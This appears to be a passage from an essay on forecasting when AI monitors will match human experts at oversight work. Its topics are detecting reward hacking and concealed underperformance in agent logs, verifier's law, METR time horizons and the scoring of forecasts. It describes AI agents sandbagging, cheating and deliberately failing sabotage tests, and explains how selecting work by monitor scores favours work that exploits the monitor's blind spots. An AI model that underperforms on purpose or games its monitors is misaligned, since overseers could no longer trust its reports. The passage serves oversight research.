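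The company can retest the missed cases, changing one condition at a time, to find out which of the five causes lowered human accuracy, since a score of 60% doesn't show this by itself. If reviewers catch the misconduct when they see only the relevant page, the original log was too long. If a specialist catches it, the reviewers lacked knowledge. If clearer instructions make reviewers agree, the standard was vague. If an extra record lets reviewers decide the case, the original inputs were incomplete.

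When none of these changes helps, either the log does not contain the answer or it contains a signal that nobody has learned to recognise. The only way to find out which may be to train a machine on cases with known answers. Experiments described earlier show that instruction, feedback and clearer rules can each raise human scores a lot. The claim that knowing the cause of low human scores also improves forecasts about machines is an inference.

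### Answers, examples and adapting targets

If expert judgement is the only source of correct answers, the forecast should be about how often the machine will agree with experts, because nobody could confirm that it was more accurate than the experts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people truly disagree about the right output, no verifier with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate.

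When counting labelled examples, the company should count the kinds of misconduct they cover as well as the number of logs. For example, nearly all the sandbagging in MALT comes from one model, so a monitor trained on those logs may learn little about how another model would underperform. General-purpose models can often do a task, such as detecting AI-written text, from written instructions alone. In that case, the company needs labels mainly for testing.

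The cases may also change in response to the monitor, even if no agent is trying to hide anything. A company that keeps only the work its monitor rates highest will also select work that exploits the monitor's mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested this on computer programs, where running the code gives the right verdict. As the system chose from more candidate programs, a measure of the learned verifiers' soundness fell from 0.94 to 0.32. With a fully reliable verifier, the chosen programs kept getting better.

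The same work derives how much an imperfect verifier costs. If its ratings have a correlation of ρ with true quality, then matching what a perfect verifier achieves with N candidates takes about

N^(1/ρ²)

candidates. With ρ = 0.5, it takes 10,000 candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing among 10. New labels can restore some of the lost accuracy, and in these experiments labels for the system's own current output were about ten times as useful as labels for random cases. A company that selects or trains agents with a monitor's scores should therefore keep checking a sample of what the monitor approves.

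### Verifier's law

A rival approach ignores human accuracy and asks how easily anyone can check an answer. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this verifier's law and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verification is easy to the extent that a task meets five conditions:

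1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing.

The reasoning is that a neural network learns most from many attempts that each get quick, accurate feedback. In an oversight task, that feedback comes from checking the reviewer's verdict. When experimenters have planted cheating in a log, a verdict on it is easy to check against their record of what they planted, but a verdict on whether a research plan will matter in ten years can't be checked for ten years.

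Wei supports the law by noting that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. This is weak evidence because, as he also notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few of the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress.

The detection studies are better evidence. Ordinary people are about equally bad at recognising AI-written text, fake media and lies, but machines do best on AI-written text, for which developers can most easily get correct labels. Recent progress also fits the law. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

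METR's latest tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are still improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

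The law's main weakness is that it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. Whether a Dutch resident has a child within three years is easy to check in population records, yet predictions from those records levelled off well below the estimated ceiling. This result is consistent with the law if the records don't contain the answer, but a forecaster needs to find out whether the inputs contain the answer, and the law doesn't help with that. A high human score does help, because it proves that the inputs contain the answer.

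A task's verifiability can also change. A mathematics answer becomes trivial to check once someone has an answer key, as Wei points out, and software can now write some checks. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for agents' tasks. On four benchmarks, its verifiers agreed with the official verdicts better than verifiers from seven simpler systems did. On one of the four, Terminal-Bench, the generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. In oversight, accepting a bad case is usually more dangerous than rejecting a good one, so the overall agreement rate is not enough to choose between verifiers.

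A task may look impossible to verify only because early attempts at it are so poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the example of reproducing an experiment. Almost every attempt failed to get the whole reproduction right until GPT-5, but models had been meeting more of the task's 14 requirements since GPT-3.5. The pass rate alone would have hidden those three years of progress.

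Another predictor is how well a model can do the work it would check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that across tasks, models' accuracy at solving problems correlated strongly with their accuracy at verifying solutions. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, were easier to verify than the difficulty of solving them would suggest. A company can easily measure this by having the planned monitor do some of the agents' tasks.

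### How fast progress moves the date

A forecast also depends on how quickly models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models now complete half of the tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, if the answers can be checked.

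The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human working time are systematically off. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

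A longer time horizon may not mean a proportional gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

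Oversight also usually needs much better than 50% reliability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis in which the success rate falls exponentially with task length. If that is right, a model that completes 50% of 27-hour tasks would complete 99% only of tasks that take about 23 minutes or less.

Models may perform far worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies measured. If the extrapolated and measured horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about a year and a half behind. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay may be longer. The gap could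 be widening partly because employees give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### The record of AI forecasts

Past forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

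| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for AI on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's score for AI on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters' 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI researchers' median date for solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

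Todd attributes some of his own errors to treating benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Extrapolating the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) works better. If models released a year apart catch 60% and then 75% of planted cases, the odds have doubled from 1.5 to 3. If that trend continues, the odds will reach 6 the next year (an 86% catch rate) and 12 the year after (92%). A straight line would give 90% and then 105%, which is impossible.

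Other forecasts have predicted change too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only one had come true. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the boldest public claims, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general. Several of its misses concern what organisations would do with AI, whereas most of the underestimates in Todd's list concern what AI could do. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far. A forecaster should therefore give one date for when a machine will match the experts and a later one for when an organisation will accept the machine's verdict as final.

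Margondai and colleagues find that when machines catch up with experts on well-defined tasks that someone can score, they have often gone from clearly below the experts to level or better in one to two years. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts about a year later. The estimate of one to two years comes only from tasks on which machines did catch up, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they will.

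### Missing information

Faster progress lets machines reach the best accuracy attainable from a given set of inputs sooner, but it doesn't raise that accuracy. If an honest failure and deliberate underperformance produce identical logs, next year's model will be no better at telling them apart than this year's. Progress can help indirectly, for example by making it practical for an AI auditor to question the agent or rerun its work. But the auditor then has different inputs, so the forecaster should treat this as a new task.

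It therefore helps to split a forecast into two probabilities:

P(success by a date) = P(the inputs contain enough information) × P(a machine uses it well enough by then, if they do)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the logs contain enough information for the task. The forecaster also thinks that, if they do, a machine has a 50% chance of being able to use it by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2029. The forecasts for those dates are then 30% and 54%. Faster model improvement should not raise the forecast above 60% unless someone finds new evidence about the information in the logs.

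If unaided reviewers meet the threshold with the same inputs, the first probability is close to 100%. A low human score hardly changes it unless the company knows why people fail.

### Three worked forecasts

The probabilities in this table are illustrative. They show how to apply the procedure, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Standard and date | Enough information | Reached in time, if so | Forecast |
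|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% of planted open cheating in agents' logs, end of 2027 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Catch 90% of concealed underperformance, end of 2027 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Pick the research idea that will do better on set benchmarks in 75% of pairs, end of 2028 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Pick the research plan that will prove more valuable over ten years in 75% of pairs, end of 2028 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
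| Find 80% of subtle flaws planted in safety arguments, end of 2028 | 95% | 65% | 62% |
| Find half of the unplanted flaws that a panel has confirmed, end of 2028 | 80% | 35% | 28% |

For the logs, the false-positive rate must be at most 1%, and the agents must be models released in the six months before the test. The company has no human baseline from the same logs, but it hardly needs one for open cheating, because the logs contain the cheating commands. Experimenters can plant as many cases as they like, and verdicts on those cases meet all five of Wei's conditions. In the 2026 repeat of METR's test, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking with a 5% false-positive rate. The forecast is below 80% because the 1% limit is stricter than that, and newer agents may cheat in less obvious ways.

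The forecast for detecting concealed underperformance is much lower, at 30%, because detection hardly improved between METR's test and the 2026 repeat, and some logs may not contain the evidence. If a company found that people could identify these cases from the logs alone, the forecast should rise sharply. If people failed, it should fall only a little, unless they had studied many examples with feedback.

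Research plans are harder to forecast because "value" needs a definition. Here it could mean how many later projects use the plan's results within ten years. Experts in the study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at choosing between research ideas, so their score is no evidence that the descriptions contain the information needed to choose correctly. The trained model in the same study scored well below 75% on unpublished ideas, which is why the short-term probability in the table is below 50%.

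Wu and colleagues tested models on longer-range questions about scientific advances. GPT-5.4 correctly picked, 79% of the time, which technical approach would produce an advance, compared with 25% for guessing. But the six models scored only about 44% to 53% when predicting whether a described advance would happen by a given date, less than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". Their predicted dates were on average 5 to 36 months too late.

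Those results may make the models look worse than they are. Many of the questions describe a very specific finding, such as a particular effect of two new drugs in mice, so it is sensible to predict that any one of these findings won't appear by the deadline. The date questions also covered only advances published by March 2026. That sample leaves out similar advances that haven't happened yet, so even a good forecaster's dates would look late.

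AI systems have improved quickly at ordinary forecasting questions, which later events settle. De Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team was 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.26 points behind in summer 2026, a statistical tie.

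This progress may not carry over to research plans. Choosing a plan requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if someone funds it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open problems for AI forecasters. Nobody learns what a rejected plan would have achieved, so there is often no outcome to compare with the funded plan's. Plans from 2015 have known outcomes, but the training data of current models describes many of them. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before the plans, and that model would probably be weaker than current ones.

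A safety argument is a developer's written case that an AI system is safe enough to use. A developer might argue that a model cannot carry out sabotage because it failed a test of sabotage skills, overlooking the possibility that it failed deliberately. An attentive reader can find this flaw from the text alone, so the table gives a high probability that the document contains the necessary information. The probability is lower for unplanted flaws because some depend on facts outside the document, such as whether the developer ran a test as described.

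The evidence about models is mixed. GPT-5 agreed with human judges of mathematical proofs about as often as the judges agreed with each other, but METR found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Safety arguments resemble both proofs and philosophical arguments. METR has only a few judgement tasks, as Faisal notes, so the human advantage it found is a poor basis for predicting when a task will be automated. But it does suggest that philosophical arguments contain information that models are not yet using.

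There are also few published safety arguments to learn from, and specialists may disagree about whether a weakness is serious. If an AI system writes many versions of a safety argument and the developer submits the one that its AI reviewer rates highest, the remaining flaws will be ones the reviewer tends to miss. Even a machine that found 80% of planted flaws would therefore not be ready to approve safety arguments on its own. The harm from a mistaken approval could far outweigh the expense of a specialist's time, so the cost formula favours using both the specialist and the machine as long as the specialist catches some flaws that the machine misses.

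### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast needs a written rule for deciding whether it came true, including who runs the test and what happens if nobody does. The simplest way to score it is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 76% scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.58 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Fithian used several such rules to check that the new estimates of time horizons predicted models' successes better than the old ones.

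A forecaster can give a range for a quantity or a date. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had changed the tasks by then. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 60% of results should fall between the 20% and 80% points, so one result can't show whether the ranges were too narrow.

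A company could use the same scores to test how useful human accuracy is for forecasting. Before each trial of a monitor, it would record one forecast based only on the human baseline, one based only on verifier's law, and one based on the full procedure. If two methods' Brier scores differed by 0.05 on average, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the company would need about 125 forecasts from each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several companies could reach that number by pooling their results.

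The forecasts should also come from several different years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that takes two years at double the old speed would take 16 months at triple speed and about three years at 1.3 times. An error in this rate would affect every forecast made at the same time, so a hundred forecasts from one year could all be wrong for the same reason.
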